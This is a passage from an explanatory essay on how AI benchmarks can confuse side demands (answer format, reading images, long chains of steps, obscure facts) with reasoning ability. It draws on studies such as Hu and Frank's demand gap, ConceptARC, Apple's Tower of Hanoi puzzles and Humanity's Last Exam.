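Rubio-Fernández, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2017) disputed this conclusion in *Can processing demands explain toddlers’ performance in false-belief tasks?*, replying that results from other tasks that require children to suppress little challenge the explanation. A child might also pass Emma's story just by pointing to the container where the apple used to be. Making a test less demanding can create a shortcut, and the same problem arises with language models.

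Infants show a similar split between what they know and what they do. According to *Investigating the social environment of the A‐not‐B search task*, infants of three and a half months look longer when a drawbridge seems to pass through a hidden object that should have stopped it. Yet nine-month-olds who have found a toy in one place often keep searching there after watching someone hide it in another. *Executive functioning in the first 24 months* explains that to search correctly, an infant also has to remember the new location and hold back a reach that worked before.

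*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that any comparison between people and machines should also distinguish performance from competence. A fair comparison would give both similar obstacles to showing what they know.

### The demand gap in language models

*Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (Hu and Frank, 2024) tested whether task demands hurt weak models more than strong ones. It compared two ways of testing the same ability, one with heavier demands than the other. A model's *demand gap* is how much its score drops from the lighter version to the heavier one. Weak models should do badly on both versions if they lack the ability, but they should show the largest gaps if the demands are hiding it.

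Hu and Frank used two contrasts. The first compared having the model write the answer (*production*) with testing whether it favoured the right answer among fixed options (*forced choice*). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, so researchers can check which option gets the highest probability without asking the model to choose.

They applied this contrast to two kinds of reasoning. For analogical reasoning, the model had to complete a grid of digits such as this one:

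| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 9 3 | 8 9 2 | 1 9 7 |
| 8 4 7 | 1 4 3 | 5 4 2 |
| 1 2 2 | 5 2 7 | ? |

The middle digit is constant along each row, and the first and last digits come from the same sets in a different order, so the answer is 8 2 3. Reflective reasoning means resisting a wrong answer that seems obvious. For example, if a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, the coat costs $1.50, not $3.

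Hu and Frank's second contrast was between asking a model for a judgement about language and measuring its probabilities directly. For word prediction, they measured the probability of a passage's last word, either straight after the passage or after a prompt asking which word was most likely to come next. For grammar, they either asked the model which of two sentences was more correct or checked whether it gave "Rachelle had bought that chair" a higher probability than "Rachelle had bought that chairs".

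They tested 13 open models from five families, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

| Ability | Heavier demands | Lighter demands | Evidence that the gap shrinks in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning | Write the missing digits | Favour the right option | p = 0.009 |
| Reflective reasoning | Write the answer | Favour the right answer over the tempting one | Not significant |
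| Word prediction | Answer a question about the next word | Give the word a high probability | p = 0.005 |
| Grammar | Say which sentence is correct | Give the correct sentence a higher probability | p = 0.046 |

A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if model size made no difference to the gap, so these figures show how strong the evidence is, not how large the effect is. The evidence for grammar is borderline. On both reasoning tasks, the pattern didn't hold for the Pythia family, where the gap stayed fairly flat across model sizes.

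For the tasks scored as right or wrong, Hu and Frank measured the gap in *log odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is accuracy. They did this because gaps in percentage points shrink as accuracy nears 100%. A rise from 50% to 70% is the same in log odds as a rise from 95% to about 98%. So if the gap shrinks in log odds, the reason is not just that large models have less room to improve.

They also tested OLMo 7B at ten stages of its training. On the analogies, its forced-choice score rose faster than its production score early on. In word prediction, its score on the direct measure quickly levelled off at a high value, while its score on the question version kept climbing. The same ability would seem to emerge at different times depending on the test.

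Guessing complicates the first contrast. A model that knows nothing will favour the right one of two answers about half the time but will almost never write it, so a large gap between the two scores can appear without any hidden ability. On the reflective problems, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the tempting one, but they much preferred other, odd answers to both. This is weak evidence of hidden reflective reasoning. The analogy result is more persuasive because the forced-choice score rose during training, whereas it would have stayed flat if the model were only guessing.

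Guessing is less of a problem in grammar tests, because it earns 50% in both versions. If a model scores well above 50% when tested through its probabilities but close to 50% on direct questions, the direct questions must miss some of its knowledge of grammar. So some of the clearest evidence for the demand gap concerns knowledge of language rather than reasoning.

The models were also small by today's standards and had no extra training in following instructions. Being asked a question directly is probably much less demanding for current models. The general pattern could still hold for demands that are hard for weaker current models, such as reading images.

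### How a demand can create a gap

If demands hurt weak models more, a benchmark maker can widen the gap between strong and weak models without adding any reasoning. Suppose that to solve a puzzle, a model has to read a grid and infer a rule from it, and that it passes only if it does both:

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{reads the grid}) \times P(\text{infers the rule} \mid \text{reads the grid})$$

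Suppose two models each infer the rule 90% of the time when they read the grid correctly. The weak model reads it correctly 50% of the time and the strong one 95%. The weak model scores $0.50 \times 0.90 = 45\%$ and the strong one $0.95 \times 0.90 \approx 86\%$. The benchmark separates them by about 40 points, and none of that gap comes from reasoning.

A small difference in how accurately models read each grid can become a large difference in how often they read a whole puzzle correctly. If a puzzle has three worked examples, each with a "before" and an "after" grid, and one test grid, the model must read seven grids. A model that reads each grid correctly 91% of the time gets all seven right about half the time, while one that reads each correctly 99.3% of the time gets all seven right about 95% of the time.

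The harder tests that Epoch AI recommends, such as matching furniture parts in a photograph to the steps in a manual, may be hard because of something other than the reasoning they require. Adversarial filtering adds to this risk by favouring items that place heavy demands on models.

### Other studies of demands

*Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) tested models on the n-back task, a memory test in which each letter has to be compared with the one shown *n* places earlier. The researchers compared how probable the models found answers that fitted the 1-back, 2-back and 3-back versions of the task. They concluded that the weakest model did badly because it had not understood the task, not because it couldn't remember the letters.

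Larger models don't always handle task demands better. In *CogBattery* (2026), a set of psychological tasks for language models, models placed a high or low wager by choosing A or B. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, whichever letter stood for the high wager. Their bets mostly reflected a bias toward one letter, even in some models that did well on the underlying task. On seven of the 13 tasks, more than 70% of the models were far from the human average, and the gap didn't consistently shrink with model size.

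*BabyReasoningBench* (2026) compared two very small models on reasoning tasks adapted from child psychology. The larger averaged 53.6% and the smaller 52.2%, and both did much better on some tasks than others. The models may be too weak and too similar to show a demand gap, but the result illustrates that scale doesn't always improve scores in a given format.

Test makers also can't assume that multiple choice is less demanding than writing an answer. Hu and Frank mention another study in which models did better at writing answers than at choosing among options, possibly because some wrong options were designed to be tempting. *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers usually assess young children's language by what they say, because judging sentences demands a lot of them.

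### Seeing the grid and inferring the rule

Some of the best evidence on perception comes from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to measure the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. People see the grids as coloured pictures, while language models usually get them as rows of numbers that stand for the colours.

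In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three models 480 simpler puzzles of this type, from the ConceptARC set, as text and as images. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved without tools. The last column also counts correct text answers that were in the wrong format.

| Model | Images | Text | Text, any answer format |
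|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.6 | 77.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.2 | 60.2 | 72.5 |

People, who saw images, solved 73%. The image column alone would suggest that all three models were hopeless at these puzzles, and the text column alone would put o3 ahead of people. The last column shows that even a minor demand like formatting can affect a ranking. Claude was behind Gemini under strict scoring, but ahead when formatting didn't count. Re-scoring changed little for most of the other model settings.

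Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule, then judged by hand whether it was the one the puzzle's designers intended. With images and programming tools, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the right grid on only 29.2%. Gemini gave the intended rule on 23.5% and the right grid on 5.8%. The models had therefore worked out some rules that their accuracy didn't reflect. Depending on the model, visual errors such as misjudging the size of a grid affected 49% to 77% of the image puzzles that the team could assess.

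The text scores, by contrast, overstate how well the models grasped the intended rules. With tools, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples but missed the intended idea, compared with about 7% for people. One puzzle called for removing the top and bottom objects, but Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size and then by colour number, and remove the first two. The colour numbers were arbitrary labels that someone looking at the picture would never see. Converting the puzzles to text therefore removed a visual demand but gave the models misleading patterns to exploit, so the difference between the two scores doesn't measure perception alone.

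*Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) separated the two steps more directly. A model first described each image in words, seeing only one at a time so that it couldn't compare them and give away the rule. The same model or another one then tried to solve the puzzle with these descriptions added. When GPT-4o did both steps, its score rose from 8% to 20% on Mini-ARC, a set of small ARC puzzles, and from 62% to 73% on Bongard-LOGO, where the solver has to find what a group of drawings has in common.

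Their most informative experiment used ACRE, a set of puzzles about which objects make a board light up. It paired a strong model's eyes with a weak model's reasoning:

| Who describes the images | Who solves the puzzle | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No separate description | LLaVA-1.5 (weak) | 22.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-1.5 | 34.5% |
| GPT-4o (strong) | LLaVA-1.5 | 82.5% |
| No separate description | GPT-4o | 93.0% |

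Good descriptions closed 60.5 of the 71 points between the two models, about 85% of the gap. Before this experiment, the gap could easily have been mistaken for a difference in reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' working and traced about 80% of the failures to perception. That probably overstates perception's role, because they attributed each failure to its earliest mistake, and a model that misread a grid might have failed to find the rule anyway. In a sample of 50 Mini-ARC puzzles, adding descriptions reduced perception errors from 39 to 24, but reasoning errors rose from 5 to 13. Roughly half of the drop in perception errors was therefore offset by new reasoning errors. Perception was a large part of the difficulty on Mini-ARC, but a model that read every grid correctly would still have failed many of the puzzles.

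Other work suggests the same thing but doesn't separate the steps as well. *Understanding LLMs' Fluid Intelligence Deficiency* (2025) showed GPT-4o pictures of small ARC grids and asked it to copy them out as numbers. GPT-4o got the size right about half the time and copied none of the grids correctly. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (Hu, Cy and colleagues, 2025) trained an image-processing model only on ARC data, and the model solved 60.4% of the puzzles in the first version of ARC. Treating the puzzles as pictures therefore works well, but the model still had to pick up each rule somehow, so the score doesn't measure how much of the task is seeing.

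### When text is the harder format

ARC-AGI-3, a later test in the same series, replaces the static puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. In *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, Banwait (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro play the first level of one game and varied only the format of the board. Given the board as a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, the model used 200 to 300 actions, kept running into walls and never reached the goal. With a picture of the same board, it reached the goal in 12 to 24 actions, compared with about 10 for people.

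The picture was the easier format here, but on ConceptARC it was much harder. The models and tasks differ, but a board of 4,096 numbers is also far larger than a typical ARC grid, and it is hard to tell from such a list which squares are neighbours. Which format is harder seems to depend on the material and the model.

Banwait's comparison is only suggestive, because the model played once in each format. A second experiment is harder to interpret. On a later level, the model failed with screenshots alone but finished in six actions after reading a briefing on what each object was and how the game worked. Banwait takes this as evidence that the model could already plan. But ARC-AGI-3 is meant in large part to test whether a model can find out how a game works, so the briefing removed much of the reasoning as well as the need to recognize the objects.

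### Humanity's First Exam

The studies of still puzzles tested models that are now old, and newer models have much better vision. The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark of 544 simple questions. One question is how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

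The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The benchmark's main score is stricter, estimating how often a model would get all four variants in a group right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The same five models scored between 80.5% and 92.4% on that measure.

Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning also helped much less on vision questions than on mathematical and rule-following ones. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high effort, its strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the vision questions. If weak reasoning had caused the visual errors, extra reasoning should have fixed more of them.

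People and models did worst on different kinds of questions. On the benchmark's original questions, people were most accurate on vision (84%) and least accurate on mathematics and rule-following (76%). On the questions in the final test, models averaged 83% on vision and 98% on mathematics and rule-following. A picture that seems to people like a harmless way to present a problem can be the hardest part of the problem for a model.

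Vision also separated the leading models more than the other categories did. Among the top nine, strict scores spanned about 28 points on vision questions, compared with 15 on mathematics and rule-following. If a reasoning benchmark relies on similar pictures, some of the difference in models' scores would probably come from vision.

The 73% figure is specific to this set of questions. Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of a small group of models had answered wrongly, and 58% of the final questions include an image. Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models under test, labelled the causes of the errors from one failed answer per model and question, but a second model put the share of perception errors at 72%. The result on extra effort is less general, because some models, such as Gemini 4 Neon, did about as well overall at low effort as at high.

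### Whether reading the problem is part of reasoning

One could object that reading a problem is part of solving it. A detective who overlooks footprints has failed, even if every deduction from the other clues is sound. Real problems rarely come with the relevant facts already listed, so a test that lists them may leave out the most important step, which is picking them out.

Whether a difficulty counts as a side demand depends on what the makers of the test say it measures. In Hu and Frank's arithmetic example, larger numbers make the arithmetic itself harder, while turning a sum into a story or a set of pictures changes the other demands of the task. Reading the story is a side demand in a test of arithmetic, but it is part of what the test measures if the test is meant to show whether someone can use arithmetic in daily life.

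ARC is a mixed case. Chollet designed it around basic ideas that people seem to have from very early in life, including the idea that the world contains objects, so recognising a block of red squares as one object is part of what ARC is supposed to measure. It is much harder to argue that ARC should also test whether a model can count the exact number of rows in a picture or remember which number stands for red.

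Humanity's First Exam openly tests seeing as one of its skills, so a counting error there is a legitimate failure. But a low score on a test that mixes seeing and inferring doesn't by itself show that a model is bad at inferring. The cause could be poor vision, which needs a different fix from poor inference.

### How to test for a demand

A researcher can test whether a demand explains a gap by removing the demand, keeping everything else the same, and comparing how much each model improves. The table shows three invented cases, each with a weak and a strong model that must read a grid and then infer a rule.

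| What differs between the models | Scores with the reading demand | Scores without it |
|---|---|---|
| Only reading | 45% and 86% | 90% and 90% |
| Both reading and inference | 30% and 86% | 60% and 90% |
| Only inference | 20% and 45% | 40% and 90% |

In the first case, the gap disappears. In the second, it shrinks from 56 points to 30, and the rest comes from inference. In the third, both models read only half the grids correctly, so removing the demand doubles both scores and widens the gap from 25 points to 50. The demand affected both models equally, since the strong model's score is 2.25 times the weak one's both before and after, so the wider gap doesn't mean that the demand had been helping the weak model. When a model has to get through several steps to pass, ratios are a better guide than differences in points.

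It is hard to remove the side demand without changing anything else. Banwait's briefing also explained how the game worked, and the text version of ConceptARC gave models colour numbers they could exploit. Wang and colleagues guarded against the first problem by having the model describe each image on its own. A researcher can guard against the second by shuffling the colour numbers, since a model that has grasped the intended rule should give the same answer whichever number stands for red. If the new version has answer options, the analysis also has to allow for lucky guesses.

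Another useful check is to add the demand back, as Setoh and colleagues did with the toddlers. If a description of the images lets a weak model solve a puzzle, the model should fail again when useless text of the same length replaces the description. If it still succeeds, the improvement may have come from the extra text or the extra attempt. Each version also needs several runs, especially when the models' scores are close.

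Epoch AI's furniture task would be a good place to test whether reading pictures explains the gap between models. Researchers could give the models a written list of the parts in the photograph and the parts shown at each step of the manual, without saying which ones match. If the weaker models then caught up with the stronger ones, most of the original gap would have come from reading the pictures. If all the models improved by the same factor, the pictures would have made the task harder without explaining why some models did better than others.

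## Long problems and the accumulation of small errors

A model can still fail a puzzle with no pictures and no awkward answer format if the puzzle has enough steps. Many graded tests get harder by adding steps while keeping the rules the same. More steps make a slip more likely, so strong models may do better on the harder levels because they slip less often, even if they are no better at working out what to do.

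### How small errors add up

Suppose a model gets each step of a problem right with probability $p$, that an error on one step doesn't affect the chance of an error on another, and that the model never corrects a mistake. It gets two steps right with probability $p \times p$, and $n$ steps right with probability

$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n$$

The usual example is Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may sit on a smaller one. With $n$ disks the shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 10 disks take 1,023. The table shows the chance of a perfect solution.

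| Disks | Moves | $p = 0.99$ | $p = 0.999$ | $p = 0.9999$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0% | 2% | 66% |

To find the length that a model solves half the time, set $p^n = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and take logarithms of both sides. This gives $n \ln p = -\ln 2$, so

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln p}$$

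If a model gets each step right with independent probability $p$, it has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error when $p = 0.99$, 693 when $p = 0.999$ and 6,931 when $p = 0.9999$. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can therefore solve problems about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

This is enough to gate a test. On five disks, models with $p = 0.999$ and $p = 0.9999$ score within three points of each other, but on ten disks they are 54 points apart. The fall can also look sudden, because each extra disk doubles the number of moves and so roughly squares the success rate. The model with $p = 0.999$ drops from 77% on eight disks to 2% on twelve, although its error rate per move stays the same.

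A model will do better than $p^n$ if it checks its work, and worse if one error makes the next more likely. A single average value of $p$ will also be misleading if a few steps are much harder than the rest.

### Apple's four puzzles

The best-known study of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on four puzzles whose size they could vary:

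| Puzzle | Task | What grows | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg | Disks | $2^n - 1$ moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers along a row with one empty space | Checkers | $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves |
| River Crossing | Get $n$ actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Pairs | 11 crossings for three pairs |
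| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Roughly proportional to $n$ |

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked the list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had up to 64,000 tokens for each answer, and every model made 25 attempts at each size. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, which varied by model and puzzle, the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero. On Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models started to fail at seven or eight disks.

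As the puzzles grew, the models wrote more reasoning before answering, but near the point of collapse they started to write less, even though they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign of a basic limit on how these models' reasoning scales.

Solution length did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi, but in River Crossing with three pairs it typically went wrong around the fourth of 11 crossings. A constant error rate per move can't explain that, because a model that gets through 100 moves half the time should get through 11 about 93% of the time.

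### The replies, and the answers to them

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) made three main objections, one of which was that the models were running into limits on the length of their answers. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which is over the limit. One model had written that it would stop there to avoid making the answer too long.

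But the models failed well before 12 disks. Lawsen's first version put the limit at six or seven, close to the observed collapse, by assuming that models write out the whole list again at every step. Readers pointed out that they don't, and Lawsen corrected the estimate. Lawsen then argued that models misjudge how much room they have and stop early.

Output limits fit the drop in effort, but they seem to explain little of the collapse at eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. In a revised version of their study, Shojaee and colleagues report that the first wrong move on eight disks came at around move 40 of 255, when the model had not yet run out of room. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still broke down at around eight disks, although they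 made only 10 attempts at each size.

A small, constant chance of error on each move could produce early errors. If the first error comes after 40 moves on average, the chance $p$ of getting each move right is about 0.975, and a model would finish 255 moves only 0.2% of the time. But with the same $p$, it would solve the five-disk puzzle only 46% of the time, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect on that puzzle. Claude also sometimes made its first error sooner with 12 disks than with 10. The error rate per move must have risen with the size of the puzzle, so $p^n$ with a fixed $p$ is too simple. The model's shorter reasoning on large puzzles may partly explain this rise.

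Lawsen's second objection was correct. The original study included unsolvable River Crossing puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, and counted every failure against the models. Shojaee and colleagues dropped these puzzles but replied that most of the models' accuracy had already collapsed at three pairs, where the puzzle is solvable.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable versions of River Crossing. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With four seats, one pair can ferry the others over a pair at a time, so 100 pairs take 197 crossings of the same simple kind. Shojaee and colleagues consider the larger boat a different puzzle, less suited to testing planning. That is a fair description, and it makes the comparison more useful. Since Gemini struggled only with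 the shorter version, length was not what made River Crossing difficult.

The third objection was about the form of the answer. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. Writing out the 32,767 moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is believable because the program is a textbook exercise.

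Shojaee and colleagues answered that standard programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, so writing one reveals little about understanding. They compared it to a student wanting to use software in a calculus exam. This argument has some merit, but it also weakens their own use of Tower of Hanoi, because if a model can recall the method, writing out the moves mostly tests whether it can carry the method out.

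### The same puzzles in 2026

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro passed about 80% of its tests overall and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70%. Both stayed fairly reliable on River Crossing, where the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet often failed early. On Tower of Hanoi, only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 passed the fourth difficulty level. All the models eventually failed on Checker Jumping, though GPT-5 Pro lasted longest.

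These results don't settle much about reasoning. Utsho and colleagues kept the token budget fixed as the puzzles grew, and their "collapse" category includes unfinished answers. They also expected a true reasoner to decline gradually and a pattern-matcher to decline abruptly. But a steady error rate produces an abrupt decline on Tower of Hanoi, as they point out when introducing the puzzle.

Pushkin and Abbé (*LEAD*, 2026) looked more closely at where newer models go wrong. They put the winning strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, with a fresh prompt for each. On Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across steps, and its error rate was at most 8% on any step in puzzles with up to 12 disks. On Checker Jumping, most steps were almost free of errors, but on the larger boards o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each got a few steps wrong more than half the time.

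The difference matters because voting can fix scattered errors. Suppose a model repeats a step until one answer is three votes ahead, and all its wrong answers agree. The right answer then wins with probability

$$\frac{p^3}{p^3 + (1-p)^3}$$

If the model is right 92% of the time, voting cuts its error rate from 8% to about 0.07%, but if it is right only 30% of the time, voting lowers its chance of success to about 7%. According to Pushkin and Abbé, Meyerson and colleagues used this kind of voting to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle of about a million steps without an error. With the same kind of voting, o4-mini completed Checker Jumping with 12 checkers of each colour only 16% of the time.

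Their own method has the model work out eight moves ahead whenever its answers disagree, and then vote across predictions that started from different positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate from 16% to 56%. With the same method, GPT-5.2 solved boards with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves, in 80% of runs. The best current models can do at least this well, because GPT-5.2 was run at low reasoning effort and stronger models have come out since.

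The mistakes on the hard steps look mundane. When rewriting the board after a move, o4-mini tended to drop one red checker from a long row of identical ones, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they haven't tried it. If they are right, part of the difficulty comes from the notation rather than the problem itself.

### Testing execution without planning

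The argument over Apple's puzzles conflates *planning*, which is deciding which steps to take, with *execution*, which is carrying them out. Shojaee and colleagues tried to separate the two by giving models the algorithm for two of the puzzles, and the models did no better. The algorithm for Tower of Hanoi determined every move. But the one for Checker Jumping was a search that tries each legal move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to find the solution.

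In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) designed a task that requires no planning. The model gets a list of common words, each paired with a number. In each turn it receives one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns when it had to answer without written working. Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task needs no extra knowledge or cleverness.

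Earlier errors in this task made later ones more likely. Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did at turn 100, and making the model larger didn't eliminate this effect. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong.

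The team also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate. The last column below applies the $p^n$ formula to their results.

| Model | Steps at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate per step |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

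If these rates are roughly right, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would score within one percentage point of each other on a five-step version of the task. On a 1,000-step version, GPT-5 would score about 90% and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 16%. The longer version would be an effective gate, though few people would call the task a test of reasoning.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer a different formula. They found that $p^n$ fits models' accuracy on long, repetitive tasks badly, and they argue that the errors are correlated. In their account, small inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier tokens build up over the text until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Accuracy then depends on the length $c$, a noise rate $r$ and the number of directions in which the model can plausibly go wrong. With two such directions, their formula reduces to

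$$P(\text{right}) = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

This curve stays flat for longer than $p^n$ and then drops faster. If both give 50% at length 100, the new formula gives 94% at length 50, compared with 71% for $p^n$. At length 200, the new formula gives 16%, compared with 25% for $p^n$.

The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. One task was Tower of Hanoi with scrambled disk labels and an explicit rule for which disk to move next. Accuracy still fell as the problems got longer, and Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the cause is accumulated noise, not a failure of reasoning. A good fit is only modest evidence for that, because different mechanisms can produce similar curves. An experiment on multiplication is more convincing. When the prompt had the model label each digit with its place value, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the stronger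 Gemini 2.5 Pro with an ordinary prompt.

### Answering without written working

Another way to remove output length as a factor is to forbid written working. *The NCRI domains* describes a large set of generated tests in which the model must answer immediately, usually with one number or word. In the "chain" test, the model gets a starting number and a list of instructions such as "if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, add 5". Applied repeatedly to 12, that instruction gives 6, then 3, then 8. Each step depends on the one before, and the answer is a single number however many steps there are.

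The easiest level has two or three steps, the next six to eight, and the hardest 12, with fitted difficulties of 0.34, 4.83 and 5.33. Something about the dependent steps themselves must make the longer items hard, because models can't be failing them by running out of output space or by stopping partway through writing out moves. Small errors could still build up inside the network, though some cancel out. For example, if an instruction says to subtract 9 from numbers above 10 and double the rest, then 15 and 3 both become 6, so a model that had 3 instead of 15 would now have the correct value.

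Counting steps can mislead even here. In a companion test with nested arithmetic, expressions with 8 to 12 operations have a fitted difficulty of 3.68, slightly higher than the 3.21 for expressions with 26 operations. This may be because many operations in a long expression don't depend on each other. Each level also has only 12 to 20 items, and only the strongest models took the longest expressions. A third test, about potions that change colour, looks like a chain of steps but mostly requires searching a long table of rules.

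These tests measure how many steps a model can take before it writes anything, which is narrower than reasoning in general. In the word-adding task, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't do more than six additions in one answer without written working, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, did more than 100. A low score on "chain" is therefore a poor guide to what a model can do when it can write out its steps.

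### Whether execution is part of reasoning

Utsho and colleagues define reasoning as producing a sequence of valid steps from the starting position to the goal, so they count any illegal move as a failure of reasoning. There is a good argument for treating execution as part of reasoning. One false line invalidates a proof, and keeping track of what has been established, or noticing that a step went wrong, seems to be part of thinking well. Shojaee and colleagues add that a model that can't follow a procedure reliably is unlikely to manage harder problems that depend on one.

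Sinha and colleagues hold that people have mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning. It is possible to be good at one without the other. A pocket calculator does long sums perfectly without doing anything most people would call reasoning, while a good mathematician may slip when adding a long column of figures. The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. Voting, clearer notation or a short program can help a model that makes mistakes in carrying out a workable method, but not one that has no such method.

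The second view seems better for interpreting benchmarks, except that catching one's own mistakes is probably part of reasoning. Execution improves with model size, so a test that measures mostly execution could be mistaken for a test of reasoning, as the mineral quiz could. To find out which it measures, a benchmark maker can vary length and planning separately, as the two kinds of River Crossing do almost by accident. If strong models lead only on long puzzles where the next move is obvious, the gap is in execution. If they also lead on short puzzles where the right move is hard to find, accumulated errors can't be the main reason for their lead.

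## Knowledge, memorised answers and lucky answers

A strong model's pass can be as hard to interpret as a weak model's failure. The correct answer may come from reasoning, but it may also come from knowledge of an obscure fact, a question memorised from the training data or a lucky guess.

### Questions that depend on one fact

One sample question from Humanity's Last Exam is about how many paired tendons a small oval bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. An anatomist who has read the right paper can answer at once, but almost anyone else can only guess. Another sample question requires translating a tombstone inscription from Palmyrene, an ancient Aramaic dialect, and reasoning is little help to someone who doesn't know the language.

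A third sample, from computer science, is different. Two counters stand on neighbouring points of a network. At each step, one of them, chosen at random, jumps to a random neighbour of the other's position. The model must choose, from five classes of network, the one on which every placement of the counters becomes equally likely in the long run. If a network is in two separate pieces, the counters can never leave the piece where they started. If its points split into two groups with links only between the groups, each counter stays in its own group forever. These two observations require only the definitions, and they rule out four of the five options.

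All three questions count equally towards the score. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* describes guidelines that let contributors write questions on highly specific topics, including "trivia and local customs". The organisers also looked for questions that a model could answer only with web search, and removed those with easily found answers. Facts that are hard to find remain, including some from contributors' own laboratory work.

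The exam tests more than obscure facts, since 41% of its questions are mathematics. Its organisers describe it as a measure of technical knowledge and reasoning, so the mixture is a problem only when someone cites the score as a measure of reasoning alone.

### A test built on common knowledge

In *GIM* (Grounded Integration Measure), Rohit Patel and two colleagues at Meta criticise two common ways of making tests harder. Tests such as GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam require increasingly obscure knowledge, so a model can score higher because it has read more, without reasoning better. Puzzles such as ARC require no specialist knowledge, but nobody has shown that skill at grid puzzles predicts skill at analysing a contract.

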